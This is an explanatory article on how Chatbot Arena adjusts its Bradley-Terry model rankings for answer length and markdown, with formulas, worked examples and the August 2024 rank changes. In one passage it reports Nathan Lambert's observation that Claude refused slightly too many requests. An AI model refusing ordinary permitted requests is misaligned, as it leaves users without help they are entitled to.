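# Style control in Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard-Auto: adjusting model rankings for length and markdown

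## How pairwise votes become a leaderboard, and why style was suspected

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks large language models by votes from visitors, who compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. LMSYS, a research group based largely at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in May 2023. The project later became a company, LMArena, now called Arena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported about 240,000 votes up to January 2024 in *Chatbot Arena*. By that summer, Chiang and colleagues counted more than 1.5 million, on over 100 models.

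Style control is a statistical adjustment that the Arena team added to this ranking in August 2024. It estimates how much the length and formatting of answers affect the votes, and removes that effect from each model's score. Arena-Hard-Auto, a related benchmark judged by a language model, later received a similar adjustment. This section explains the unadjusted ranking first because style control is a small addition to it.

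### From prompt to vote

In each comparison, or "battle", a visitor types a prompt, with no suggestions from the site, and two models answer side by side as Model A and Model B. The visitor then votes for one of them or presses "tie" or "both are bad". Anyone who can't decide after the first answers can keep chatting with both models until they prefer one. Most people don't. In the January 2024 data, conversations averaged 1.3 turns, and answers averaged about 269 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 200 English words.

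The models' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the system then draws a new pair, and the ranking excludes votes cast after the names are revealed, as well as votes from the side-by-side mode, where visitors choose the models themselves. The team also discards conversations that give a model away. At first it searched for words such as "GPT" or "Anthropic". Since July 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it has used a language model to flag prompts such as "What is your name?", which account for less than 4% of votes. Since May 2026 Arena has also counted votes from ordinary one-model chats, a tenth of which it turns into battles.

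All this keeps brand loyalty out of the vote, but voters still see how each answer looks, and they don't record why they chose it. Chiang and colleagues used pairwise comparison because they saw no practical way to hold a large crowd to one grading rubric. As a result, a vote for a correct answer is recorded the same way as a vote for an answer that was pleasant to skim.

### The Bradley-Terry model

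A plain win rate would be a poor basis for a ranking, since some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, which gives every language model a single number, its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If the two strengths are equal, each side has a one-half chance of winning. If a exceeds b by 1, A's chance is about 73%. The difference a − b is the log-odds of a win for A, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its chance of winning to its chance of losing. Predictions depend only on differences in strength, so adding the same constant to every strength changes none of them.

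The team estimates the strengths with a logistic regression. Each battle is a row, and each language model has a column, with a 1 for the model on the left, a −1 for the model on the right and zeros elsewhere. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won and 0 if it lost. The regression finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. In the notebook code reproduced in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), "both are bad" also counts as a tie, so two excellent answers and two useless ones have the same effect on the scores. The team deliberately matches models of similar strength more often, because those contests are the hardest to call, and corrects for this by giving over-represented pairings less weight in the regression.

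For its first months, the Arena used the Elo system from chess, which updates two players' ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. This suits people, who improve, but it made language models' ratings unstable, and replaying the same battles in reverse order shifted them substantially. LMSYS's December 2023 update, *Chatbot Arena*, gave two reasons for switching to Bradley-Terry: most models stay the same once released, and the team has the whole history of battles, so it can estimate every model's strength at once.

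The plain regression gives each language model a single strength score and uses no information about the prompt or the two answers. Anything a model does in nearly all of its answers, whether reasoning well or writing at length, can therefore affect its score if voters respond to it.

### Reading a gap in Arena score

Arena publishes the strengths on a scale that looks like chess ratings. The code estimates them in base-10 rather than natural logarithms, multiplies by 400 and adds 1000, a step that Arena calls "purely cosmetic". One unit of natural log-odds therefore equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points. Going the other way, the stronger model's expected win rate is 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)), which gives these values:

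| Gap in Arena score | Difference in log-odds | Expected win rate of the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 64.0% |
| 174 | 1.00 | 73.1% |
| 400 | 2.30 | 90.9% |

Since a tie counts as half a win, a win rate of 64% could mean 64 wins and 36 losses, or 54 wins, 20 ties and 26 losses.

The gaps between models are smaller in practice than a league table suggests. In December 2023, GPT-4-Turbo led LMSYS's table with 1217 points, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much weaker model by most accounts, had 1112. By the formula, GPT-4-Turbo should have won only about 65% of the battles between them. A modest advantage of any kind can therefore raise a model's score considerably. If two models are equally strong and one adopts a habit that lifts its win rate against the other from 50% to 53%, it gains a lead of about 21 points.

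### From scores to ranks

Scores are estimated from a finite number of votes, so each comes with a 95% confidence interval. Until July 2025 the team computed these intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new sets of battles at random from the real ones, refitting the scores each time and measuring how much they vary. In 2024, a model's rank on the leaderboard was 1 plus the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own.

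The results can look odd. *Arena-Rank*, which introduces LMArena's open-source ranking code, includes a plain Bradley-Terry fit to votes LMArena released in July 2025. The last column below applies the 2024 rule to the intervals from that fit.

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Place by score | Rank under the 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-2.5-pro | 1124.1 | 1117.6–1130.5 | 1 | 1 |
| gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 | 1097.9 | 1082.0–1113.8 | 2 | 2 |
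| grok-4-0709 | 1093.3 | 1078.4–1108.3 | 3 | 2 |
| o3-2025-04-16 | 1079.4 | 1072.9–1085.9 | 4 | 2 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest-20250326 | 1078.1 | 1071.3–1084.9 | 5 | 2 |
| gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06 | 1074.8 | 1064.6–1085.1 | 6 | 2 |
| deepseek-r1-0528 | 1074.5 | 1067.2–1081.8 | 7 | 3 |
| grok-3-preview-02-24 | 1071.3 | 1063.7–1078.9 | 8 | 3 |
| llama-4-maverick-03-26-experimental | 1067.2 | 1059.4–1075.0 | 9 | 4 |
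| gemini-2.5-flash | 1061.3 | 1055.3–1067.2 | 10 | 6 |

Five models share rank 2, and the next model has rank 3, though a sports table would place it 7th. Gemini 2.5 Flash is tenth by score but has rank 6, because only five models have confidence intervals entirely above its own. The models in fourth to ninth place by score are within 12 points of each other, much less than the 21 points from the hypothetical habit described above.

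GPT-4o-mini moved from rank 6 to rank 11 when the team controlled for style, which means that five models stood clearly above it before the adjustment and ten did afterwards. Some of the additional five may have had higher scores all along, but with intervals that overlapped GPT-4o-mini's. The ranks also don't show how many points the model lost, because a loss of a few points can lower a model several ranks in a crowded part of the table but may not change its rank elsewhere.

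The 2024 rule reported the best rank that the intervals allowed, which was known to favor new models with few votes and wide intervals. LMArena has since replaced it with two figures. The raw rank is the model's place by score, without ties. The rank spread runs from the best possible rank, computed as before, to the worst, which is 1 plus the number of other models whose upper bounds exceed the model's lower bound. Going by the ten models in the table, o3 would have a raw rank of 4 and a spread of 2 to 9. In July 2025 Arena also introduced a new weighting of battles, which widened the intervals and produced more ties. Because of these changes, ranks from 2024 aren't directly comparable with today's.

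### What formatting looks like to a voter

Markdown is a convention for formatting text with ordinary keyboard characters. A hash sign at the start of a line makes it a header, a hyphen or a number makes it a list item, and a pair of asterisks on each side of a phrase makes it bold. Language models write these characters into their answers, and the chat page converts them, so voters see larger headings, indented lists and bold text instead of the symbols.

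Two models asked how to descale a kettle might give the same four steps, one in plain sentences and the other in a numbered list under a header, with "white vinegar" in bold. The second answer fills more of the screen and is easier to follow while descaling the kettle, but it may also look more thorough than it is. It is hard to tell from the vote how much voters reward the layout for its usefulness and how much for its looks.

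### The puzzle of mid-2024

In July 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model meant for high-volume use, and it rose almost to the top of the Arena. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* that people would have expected it to be nowhere near the top three on a test of peak ability. Meanwhile, Anthropic's Claude models, which many users rated highly for serious work, ranked lower than their reputation suggested.

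On 29 August 2024, Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang of the Arena team took up the complaint in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They open by asking why GPT-4o-mini is so good and "Why does Claude rank so low, when anecdotal experience suggests otherwise?" The version on the site of their research group, LMSYS, titled *Does style matter?*, lists the ranks before any adjustment. GPT-4o-mini shared rank 6 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. Claude 3 Opus, the largest model of the previous Claude generation, ranked 16th.

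An obvious explanation is that visitors ask easy questions, which a small model answers as well as a large one. The Arena already partly tested this with its Hard Prompts category, which ranks models using only prompts classified as demanding. GPT-4o-mini ranked 4th there and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked 2nd, so harder questions did not push GPT-4o-mini far down. This evidence is weak because a subset has fewer votes and wider intervals, which bunches the ranks together. Lambert also suspected that the category mostly collects prompts that look hard.

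Lambert also read some of the battles that LMSYS had made public, especially those against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found two explanations. GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style of lists and line breaks, and Claude refused slightly too many requests. He gave examples rather than counts, so we can't tell from his reading how much each factor contributed. The distinction matters because correcting for headers and bullet points would not directly address refusals.

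The complaint rested on thin, "anecdotal" evidence. People who use Claude all day for programming are not a representative sample of Arena voters, and they may want different things. The programmer Simon Willison had the same misgiving about the rankings in the spring of 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model he preferred for daily use, ranked 20th. However, Chiang and colleagues had found that crowd votes agreed well with those of expert raters, which makes it unlikely that the votes were mostly noise. This agreement is weaker evidence against an effect of style, because experts may like tidy lists as much as other voters do.

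Li and colleagues illustrated the suspicion with two imaginary models. Model A writes correct code and factual, unbiased answers, but is terse. Model B is less correct but writes long, flowery responses with excellent markdown. Under the plain Bradley-Terry model, the two could have the same Arena score, and nobody looking at the leaderboard would know which was which. The team could investigate this because they had the text of every answer as well as the vote, and could count the tokens, headers, lists and bold phrases in each answer.

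## How style features enter the ranking regression

To control for style, a program first measures how the two answers in each battle differ in style. The logistic regression then estimates each model's strength together with how strongly those differences are associated with winning. The votes and the scale of the scores stay the same.

### Counting tokens, headers, lists and bold text

Li and colleagues started with four features: each answer's length in tokens and its counts of markdown headers, lists and bold elements. They released the counts and their code along with the votes. LMArena (2025) also attached "aggregated markdown and token counts" to each of the 140,000 conversations it released, so people can refit the ranking without parsing the answers.

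A style feature's value depends on the counting rule. LMSYS names the number of "markdown lists" as a feature but captions its charts with "markdown list element count". A recipe with a single list of eight steps would score 1 under the first rule and 8 under the second. *RSI Arena: Towards Recursive Self-Improvement with Human Feedback* (2026) applies Arena's style control to its own human votes and counts list items. It also sums each feature over all the turns of a battle, so a model that answers three times gets one total per feature.

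Code blocks can also distort the header count. A line that starts with a hash sign is a header in markdown but a comment in Python, so a script with ten comments could add ten headers to an answer that displays none. A counter can avoid this by deleting code blocks first. The 2024 post has no rule on code blocks or on whether the tokens inside them count toward length. Anyone reproducing the ranking for programming prompts would need to check the released code for both before trusting the header coefficient.

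In longer conversations, the measured length difference also depends on whether the shared context is counted. On LMArena's newer site, a visitor can continue after voting with two newly drawn models, which both receive the previous round's winning answer as context. About 30% of votes in the 2025 data came from these later rounds. Suppose one model writes 300 tokens and the other 100, after a shared context of 400. On the scale described below, the length difference is 0.50 if we count only the new answers and 0.17 if we add the context to both sides. The dataset stores the current exchange separately from the full conversation, so a program could compute either number.

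### Scaling the differences

The regression needs one number per feature for each battle. LMSYS takes the difference between the two counts and divides it by their sum:

(A − B) / (A + B)

Here A and B are the counts for the left-hand and right-hand answers. The result lies between −1 and 1, and swapping the answers only flips its sign. The formula divides by the sum because 20 extra tokens are barely noticeable in a long answer but can double the length of a short one. For example, 500 tokens against 520 gives −20/1020, or about −0.02, while 20 against 40 gives −20/60, or about −0.33.

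The post contrasts this with the scaling in the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. The formula it attributes to AlpacaEval is

tanh((A − B) / σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference A − B, and tanh is an S-shaped function that flattens out near −1 and 1. Only the absolute difference matters here. The table compares the two formulas, with an invented σ of 200 tokens.

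| Tokens in A | Tokens in B | (A − B) / (A + B) | tanh((A − B) / 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 520 | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| 20 | 40 | −0.33 | −0.10 |
| 200 | 1000 | −0.67 | −1.00 |
| 1000 | 1800 | −0.29 | −1.00 |

The tanh column treats the gap between a one-line reply and one twice as long about the same as the gap between 500 and 520 tokens. It also barely changes once the gap exceeds two or three standard deviations. The ratio treats every doubling of length the same, whether from 50 to 100 tokens or from 1,000 to 2,000, though a voter who has to scroll through the longest answers may weigh them differently.

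The ratio works less well for headers, lists and bold text, because many answers have none. One header against zero gives 1, and so does twelve against zero. If neither answer has a header, the formula becomes 0/0, which is undefined. The post doesn't cover this case, but the obvious choice is to treat it as no difference, or 0. Adding 1 to every denominator would also give 0 here, and would make twelve headers against zero (0.92) count for more than one against zero (0.50).

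Finally, the team normalizes each ratio across all battles. Judging by two studies that follow the method, this means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. *RSI Arena* does this, as does *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which analyzes votes from Compar:IA, a French counterpart of Chatbot Arena. One scaled unit is then one standard deviation of the ratio. If that standard deviation were 0.3 for length, one unit would correspond to a 650-token answer paired with a 350-token one.

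This last step, dividing by the standard deviation, makes the style coefficients comparable with each other. The raw units differ because a length ratio reaches 1 only if one answer is empty, whereas a header ratio reaches 1 whenever just one answer has headers. The division doesn't affect the model scores, because the change in the coefficient cancels the change in the feature. It does affect comparisons over time. If models become more alike in length, one scaled unit represents a smaller difference in tokens, so the same coefficient implies a stronger effect for a given difference.

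### The full regression

For each battle, the model predicts

P(left-hand answer wins) = sigmoid(Xᵢβ + Zᵢγ)

The symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| i | One battle, numbered from 1 to n |
| Xᵢ | The battle's row of 1 (left-hand model), −1 (right-hand model) and zeros, as in the plain regression |
| β | The model coefficients, one strength per language model |
| Zᵢ | The scaled style differences in the battle, left minus right, one entry per feature |
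| γ | The style coefficients, one per feature |
| Yᵢ | The outcome: 1 if the left-hand answer won, 0 if it lost |
| sigmoid(t) | 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), which turns log-odds into a probability |

Xᵢβ is the left-hand model's strength minus the right-hand model's. With four features, the added term Zᵢγ is the sum of four products, each a style difference multiplied by its coefficient. Setting γ to zero gives the ranking without style control.

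Style control adjusts for an answer's extra length in the same way that sports statisticians have long adjusted for home advantage. A football team's rating should not rise because it played most of its matches at home, so statisticians estimate the effect of playing at home and leave it out of the rating. The manual *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) includes home advantage among the "contest-specific" effects that its software can estimate. Unlike home advantage, extra length varies in size from battle to battle.

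Li and colleagues note that Z could include almost any measurable property, such as words associated with refusals, which Lambert suspected were losing Claude votes.

### Minimizing the loss over strengths and style together

The regression looks for the β and γ that make this average as small as possible:

(1/n) Σ BCE(sigmoid(Xᵢβ + Zᵢγ), Yᵢ)

BCE stands for binary cross-entropy. For a predicted probability p and an outcome y, it equals −y ln(p) − (1 − y) ln(1 − p), which is a penalty for having given a low probability to what actually happened. If the model predicts a 60% chance for the left-hand answer, the penalty is 0.51 when that answer wins and 0.92 when it loses. A prediction of 95% costs 3.00 when it turns out wrong. (The real calculation also weights the battles, which the formula omits.)

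At the minimum, the derivatives of the average are zero, so each language model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The prediction errors also have no remaining linear relationship with the difference in any style feature. If longer answers still won more often than predicted, a higher length coefficient would fit the votes better, and the average would not be at its minimum.

To adjust the ranking for style, the model strengths and style coefficients have to be fitted together. A higher length coefficient can then explain some of a wordy model's wins, which lowers that model's estimated strength. If the strengths were fitted first and frozen, they would already include whatever a wordy model gains on average from its wordiness. Fitting a length effect to the remaining errors would capture only part of that effect, and the ranking wouldn't change.

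Arena then ranks the models by β alone. The difference between two models' controlled scores gives the predicted win rate when every entry of Z is zero. If the models are randomly assigned to left and right, the average style difference is about zero, so a Z of zero means that the two answers match in length and formatting. The controlled ranking therefore estimates how models would compare in battles between answers with the same length and formatting, which some pairs of models may seldom produce.

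### What identifies the style coefficients

Votes can separate a model's strength from its style because the same two models are compared on many prompts, and the gap in length between their answers varies. Without that variation, either strength or style could explain why a wordy model wins often.

Suppose models C and D meet 2,000 times. In 1,000 of these battles their answers are equally long, and C wins 500. In the other 1,000, C's answer is one scaled unit longer, and C wins 562. The difference in strength between the models is the same in both sets, so it can't account for the extra 62 wins. The log-odds of a win for C rose from 0 to about 0.25, so the regression would estimate a length coefficient of about 0.25. This doesn't establish that length itself won those votes, because C may write more when it has more to say. The real regression pools such comparisons over thousands of pairs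 of models.

Suppose C's answer were always exactly one unit longer, and C won with log-odds of 0.40. C's strength advantage could be 0.40 with a length coefficient of 0, 0.15 with a coefficient of 0.25, or −0.10 with a coefficient of 0.50. All three combinations predict the same win probability for every battle, so more votes would not help distinguish them.

The same happens with more models if each has a fixed style level s and the style difference in a battle is always the left-hand model's s minus the right-hand model's s. We can then raise γ by any amount c, lower every model's strength by c times its s, and get identical predictions. Statisticians call such features static. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), a review of the theory, states that the strengths can absorb all static features. *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates* (2024) shows that the strengths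 can't fully absorb the effects of features that fluctuate enough between comparisons.

The formal requirement is a rank condition on the table that combines the X and Z columns, with one row for each battle. Apart from the arbitrary zero point of the strengths, no column may be a weighted sum of the others. Whether this holds depends on both which models met and how their answers differed, a point that *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (2026) makes for rankings in general. A model that has met only one opponent, always with the same gap in style, contributes nothing to the estimate of γ.

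*Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates* uses triangles of models to check whether γ is identifiable. Differences in strength must add up, so for models C, D and E, C's lead over D plus D's lead over E equals C's lead over E. If style differences also add up around every triangle, the regression can't separate their effect from differences in strength. Otherwise, γ is identifiable.

LMSYS's ratio is not additive. Take three models that always write 100, 200 and 400 tokens. The ratio is −0.33 for 100 against 200 and again −0.33 for 200 against 400, so additivity would require −0.67 for 100 against 400, but the formula gives −0.60. The regression would therefore return a length coefficient even though no model's length ever varied. The software would give no warning, but the estimate would be untrustworthy because it would rest entirely on the 0.07 discrepancy, which comes from the choice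 of formula.

A penalty on large coefficients can hide the same problem. Arena describes such a penalty in a post on extensions of the Bradley-Terry model, where one of its purposes is to make the solution unique when there are few votes. With static styles, the penalty alone would determine which of the equivalent solutions the regression returns. The 2024 style-control formula has no penalty term.

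Real answers vary in length from prompt to prompt, so the practical risk is an imprecise estimate of the style coefficients γ rather than exact failure. If a model's style hardly varies, its battles carry little information about γ, and an error in γ shifts the score of every model with an unusual style. If the length coefficient is 0.05 too high and a model's answers are on average one unit longer than its opponents', its controlled score comes out about 9 points too low, which is enough to change its rank where scores are close.

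The coefficients in *RSI Arena* show how imprecise these estimates can be. In the first stage of voting, the header coefficient was −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.190 to 0.174, so headers could have hurt or helped by about 30 points per unit. The bold coefficient was 0.223 in the first stage and −0.007 in the second, although the two intervals overlap. Chatbot Arena's estimates should be much more precise because it has far more votes, but Li and colleagues published them without intervals, so readers can't check their precision.

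Overlap between the features causes a milder version of the same difficulty. Long answers tend to have more bullet points, so the regression can separate the effects of length and lists only by using battles where the two diverge, such as those where the shorter answer has the longer list. According to *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), Li's team later replaced plain counts of markdown elements with their density for Arena-Hard-Auto, which should reduce the overlap. Misjudging how much to attribute to each feature affects the ranking less than misjudging their total effect, because if length and lists always rise together, shifting weight from one to the other leaves the combined correction about the same.

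### One coefficient for every prompt and model

The regression has a single length coefficient, which is the same whether the prompt is a request for a poem, a tax question or a bug report, and whether a model uses its extra tokens to give examples or to repeat itself. The effect of length is linear, so the second unit of extra length adds as much to the log-odds as the first.

Style affects votes more for some kinds of request than for others. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of models that can search the web, estimated the length coefficient separately for different kinds of request and found a smaller effect for factual lookups. That makes sense, since someone looking up a date has little use for a long answer. For models that interpret images, *VisionArena* (2024) reports that style control had a large effect on the captioning category.

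Suppose the true length coefficient is 0.40 for open-ended requests and 0.10 for lookups, each kind makes up half of the battles, and the pooled estimate is 0.25. A model that writes one unit more than its opponents on lookups, and matches them elsewhere, gains 0.10 from its length in those battles, but the correction subtracts 0.25. The regression therefore underrates it by about 26 points on lookups and roughly half that overall. It overrates a model that is wordy only on open-ended requests, because the correction removes only part of that model's advantage from length.

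Fitting each category separately would give each its own style coefficients, but each estimate would rest on fewer votes. LMArena's 2025 analysis broke the coefficients down by category and also found them fairly stable over time. This is mildly reassuring, since the mix of prompts shifted toward coding and harder questions during that period. However, the average effect of style can stay stable even if the effect differs widely between prompts, and those differences would distort a model's score.

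### A worked example

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of their battles. A's answers are one scaled unit longer, but the two models match in headers, lists and bold text. The length coefficient is 0.25, close to the value LMSYS published in 2024.

A win rate of 60% means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, and log-odds of ln 1.5 = 0.405. At 174 points per unit of log-odds, A leads by about 70 points in the plain ranking. Length accounts for 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 of the log-odds in the regression, which leaves 0.405 − 0.25 = 0.155 for the difference in strength. This corresponds to a lead of about 27 points and a win rate of 54%.

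| A's answer compared with B's | Log-odds of a win for A | Predicted win rate for A |
|---|---|---|
| One unit longer | 0.405 | 60% |
| Equally long | 0.155 | 54% |
| One unit shorter | −0.095 | 48% |

A therefore loses 43 of its 70 points but remains ahead. The regression predicts that A would still win slightly more than half the time if both models wrote at the same length. If A wrote the shorter answers, it would lose slightly more than half the time, despite its higher estimated strength.

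The subtraction is approximate because it treats A's extra length as the same in every battle, whereas real gaps vary and the sigmoid curve isn't a straight line. If A's answers were as long as B's in half of the battles and two units longer in the other half, the average gap would still be one unit, but a controlled lead of about 28 points would fit the 60% win rate better than 27. A's battles with other models matter more than this small difference, because the regression estimates A's strength from all its battles, not just those with B. The coefficient comes from the same fit, so it would also change slightly if A's votes changed.

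In the formula and the example, γ is in natural log-odds. The Arena's notebook code, however, puts the model strengths in base-10 units before multiplying them by 400. If a program scaled the style columns in the same way, a coefficient of 0.25 would be worth 100 points instead of 43, and B would be 30 points ahead of A. Converting a published coefficient into points therefore requires knowing how the code that produced it scales the style columns.

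A style coefficient describes an association. *What Wins a Vote?*, an analysis of Compar:IA, interprets its coefficients this way, as the change in log-odds associated with a difference of one standard deviation. In the example, the regression attributes 43 points to length, but A would not necessarily lose 43 points if its developer told it to write less.

### The current implementation in Arena-Rank

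The original code was part of FastChat, a software repository that the team stopped maintaining after the project became a company. Arena-Rank, an open-source Python package, replaced it, and LMArena uses the package to compute all its leaderboards. The package contains the plain Bradley-Terry model and an extension for "contextual features", which are properties of a particular battle, such as the difference in response length. The style-controlled leaderboards use this extension, and one of the package's example notebooks reproduces the calculation.

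The mathematics is the same as in 2024, but the software is different. LMArena separated data preparation from fitting, so an analyst can load a set of votes once and fit several models to it, for example with and without style features. The fitting runs on JAX, a numerical library that computes derivatives automatically and compiles the calculation. JAX and a faster method for computing confidence intervals made the package more than 30 times as fast as the FastChat version. The contextual columns can also describe things other than style. In May 2026, Arena added two that correct for biases in battles drawn from ordinary one-model chats.

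Since July 2025, LMArena has also weighted each battle in inverse proportion to how often its pairing appears. Some pairings appear far more often than others because new models have had little time to receive votes and retired models no longer receive any. If one pairing has 10,000 battles and another has 500, each battle in the smaller group gets 20 times the weight, so the two pairings have equal total weight.

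The weights also apply to the style coefficients, because the regression fits them jointly with the model strengths. A heavily sampled pair of models therefore no longer dominates the estimate of length's effect, but the estimate is less precise. By the usual formula for weighted samples, those 10,500 battles provide only about as much information about a shared coefficient as 1,900 equally weighted ones, because so much of the weight falls on the 500. This is an extreme case, but it illustrates why LMArena's intervals became wider after the change.

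The confidence intervals now come from a formula, because bootstrapping is slow with millions of battles and several extra columns. In July 2025 LMArena switched to the central limit theorem for M-estimators, a large class of estimates that minimize an average loss. In large samples, such estimates vary around the true values approximately in a bell curve, with a covariance matrix of

H⁻¹ V H⁻¹ / n

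H measures how sharply the average loss curves upward around its minimum, and V measures how much the gradient of the loss with respect to the coefficients varies from battle to battle. The confidence interval is narrow when the minimum is sharp and the gradient varies little. LMArena found these intervals nearly identical to bootstrapped ones.

In the plain fit that LMArena publishes with the package, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score has a variance of 10.85, so its 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 × √10.85, or about 6.5 points, on either side of the score. In a style-controlled fit, H and V have additional rows and columns for γ, so uncertainty about the length coefficient widens the intervals of the models whose scores depend on it most. The formula measures only sampling error, so the intervals don't cover the possibility that a single length coefficient is wrong for some prompts.

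Even with good intervals, a change in a single model's score can mislead. Bradley-Terry strengths have no natural zero, so LMArena anchors the scale in its charts of scores over time by holding an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 points. If style control raised Mixtral by 20 points relative to every other model, and Mixtral were held at 1114 in both rankings, all the others would appear to lose 20 points even though the gaps among them hadn't changed. The choice of anchor doesn't affect the gaps between models or their ranks.

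## How model rankings moved once style was controlled

In August 2024 LMSYS ran the style-controlled regression with all four features, with only the markdown counts, and with only length. Length had by far the largest coefficient, but some models moved more when the team controlled only for markdown.

### The 2024 coefficients

The table gives each coefficient, with its equivalent in Arena points in brackets.

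| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 (43) | 0.031 (5) | 0.024 (4) | 0.019 (3) |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 (19) | 0.044 (8) | 0.056 (10) |
| Length only | 0.267 (46) | – | – | – |

Take two equally strong models, one of which writes answers a full scaled unit longer than the other's. According to the first row, the wordier model should win about 56% of their battles. A full extra unit of lists would bring it only 50.8%. (The conversion treats the coefficients as natural log-odds, as the worked example did.)

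A typical correction is smaller than 43 points because a model's average length gap is usually well below one unit. A unit is one standard deviation of the length difference between two answers in a single battle, and a model that writes much more than its opponent on one prompt may write less on the next.

LMSYS calls the markdown effects "second order", meaning small, but they are probably real. With evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a coefficient on a standardized feature is roughly 2/√n, where n is the number of votes, so a million votes would give about 0.002. Overlap between the features and the weighting of battles both raise this figure, but even the coefficient for bold text, 0.019, would probably remain clearly above zero.

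The markdown coefficients shrink when length enters the regression because answers with more markdown also tend to be longer. In the markdown-only version, the regression has no length column, so the list count picks up some of the votes that go with length. For lists, the relationship is approximately

0.111 ≈ 0.031 + 0.249 × d

where d is the extra length that accompanies one extra unit of lists, with headers and bold text held equal. (The formula is exact for ordinary linear regression and only approximate for logistic regression.) Solving it gives d ≈ 0.32, so an answer with one more unit of lists was about a third of a unit longer. The same calculation gives 0.08 for headers and 0.15 for bold text. Lists therefore overlapped with length the most, and their coefficient lost the most, falling by 72%.

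The length coefficient falls only from 0.267 to 0.249 when the regression also controls for markdown. Omitting markdown could inflate the length coefficient only slightly, because the three markdown coefficients add up to just 0.074 in the regression with both. Longer answers still tended to beat shorter ones with the same amount of markdown, while extra markdown gave only a slight advantage between answers of the same length.

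Formatting may still matter to voters. If a model turns a paragraph into a bulleted list and adds three points to fill it out, the joint regression attributes most of the resulting advantage to length.

### Overall ranks in August 2024

LMSYS listed ranks for 20 leading models under each version. This table shows 13 of them.

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
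| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 7 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4-1106-preview | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
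| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024 preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |

With length and markdown controlled jointly, nine of the 20 models rose, six fell and five kept their rank. The average move was 2.9 places. The top barely changed, with ChatGPT-4o-latest staying first and the two experimental versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro staying at rank 2.

Most of the interesting movement was among five models that had tied at rank 6. Two were large, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B. The other three, GPT-4o-mini, Grok-2-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, were small models that their developers sold as cheaper and faster. With style control, the large models ranked 4 and 6, and the small ones 9, 11 and 18.

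This partly addresses the complaint of that summer, since GPT-4o-mini no longer ranked alongside Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained only two places and still ranked behind two Gemini models and two versions of GPT-4o. People who considered it the best model available would have needed another explanation for the remaining gap, such as the refusals Lambert noticed. The regression doesn't separate padding from useful detail, so it can't show whether the small models deserved to fall.

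### Why markdown control moved Claude 3 Opus further

Controlling for markdown alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 8th, while controlling for length alone moved it only to 14th, even though length has the larger coefficient.

The size of a correction depends on the coefficient and on how far the model's style differs from its opponents'. A large length coefficient barely changes the score of a model whose answers are of ordinary length. A model that uses much less markdown than its rivals can gain a lot from the smaller markdown coefficients, especially since there are three. In the markdown-only version, they add up to 0.211, or 37 points for a model that differs by one unit on all three markdown measures.

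LMSYS's tables list each model's rank but not its average style, so the style gaps below are invented. Applying the published coefficients to these gaps for three kinds of model reproduces the patterns in the ranks.

| Invented model | Length gap | Gap on each markdown feature | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly short, little markdown | −0.2 | −0.8 | +9 points | +29 | +19 |
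| Long, heavy markdown | +0.6 | +0.75 | −28 | −27 | −36 |
| Short, heavy markdown | −0.3 | +0.6 | +14 | −22 | +5 |

The first row matches Claude 3 Opus, which gained least under length control, most under markdown control and an intermediate amount under both. GPT-4-1106-preview, an OpenAI model from November 2023, has almost the same ranks, so the pattern isn't unique to Claude. Perhaps both models date from before developers had their models format nearly every answer, though the ranks alone aren't enough to confirm that.

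The invented figures also suggest that rank 8 was too high for Opus. Without a length column, the markdown counts partly stand in for length, so the regression raises a model with little markdown as if its answers were also short. If Opus's answers were nearly normal in length, part of that adjustment was a mistake. Controlling for length and markdown together accounts for length directly and puts Opus at 10.

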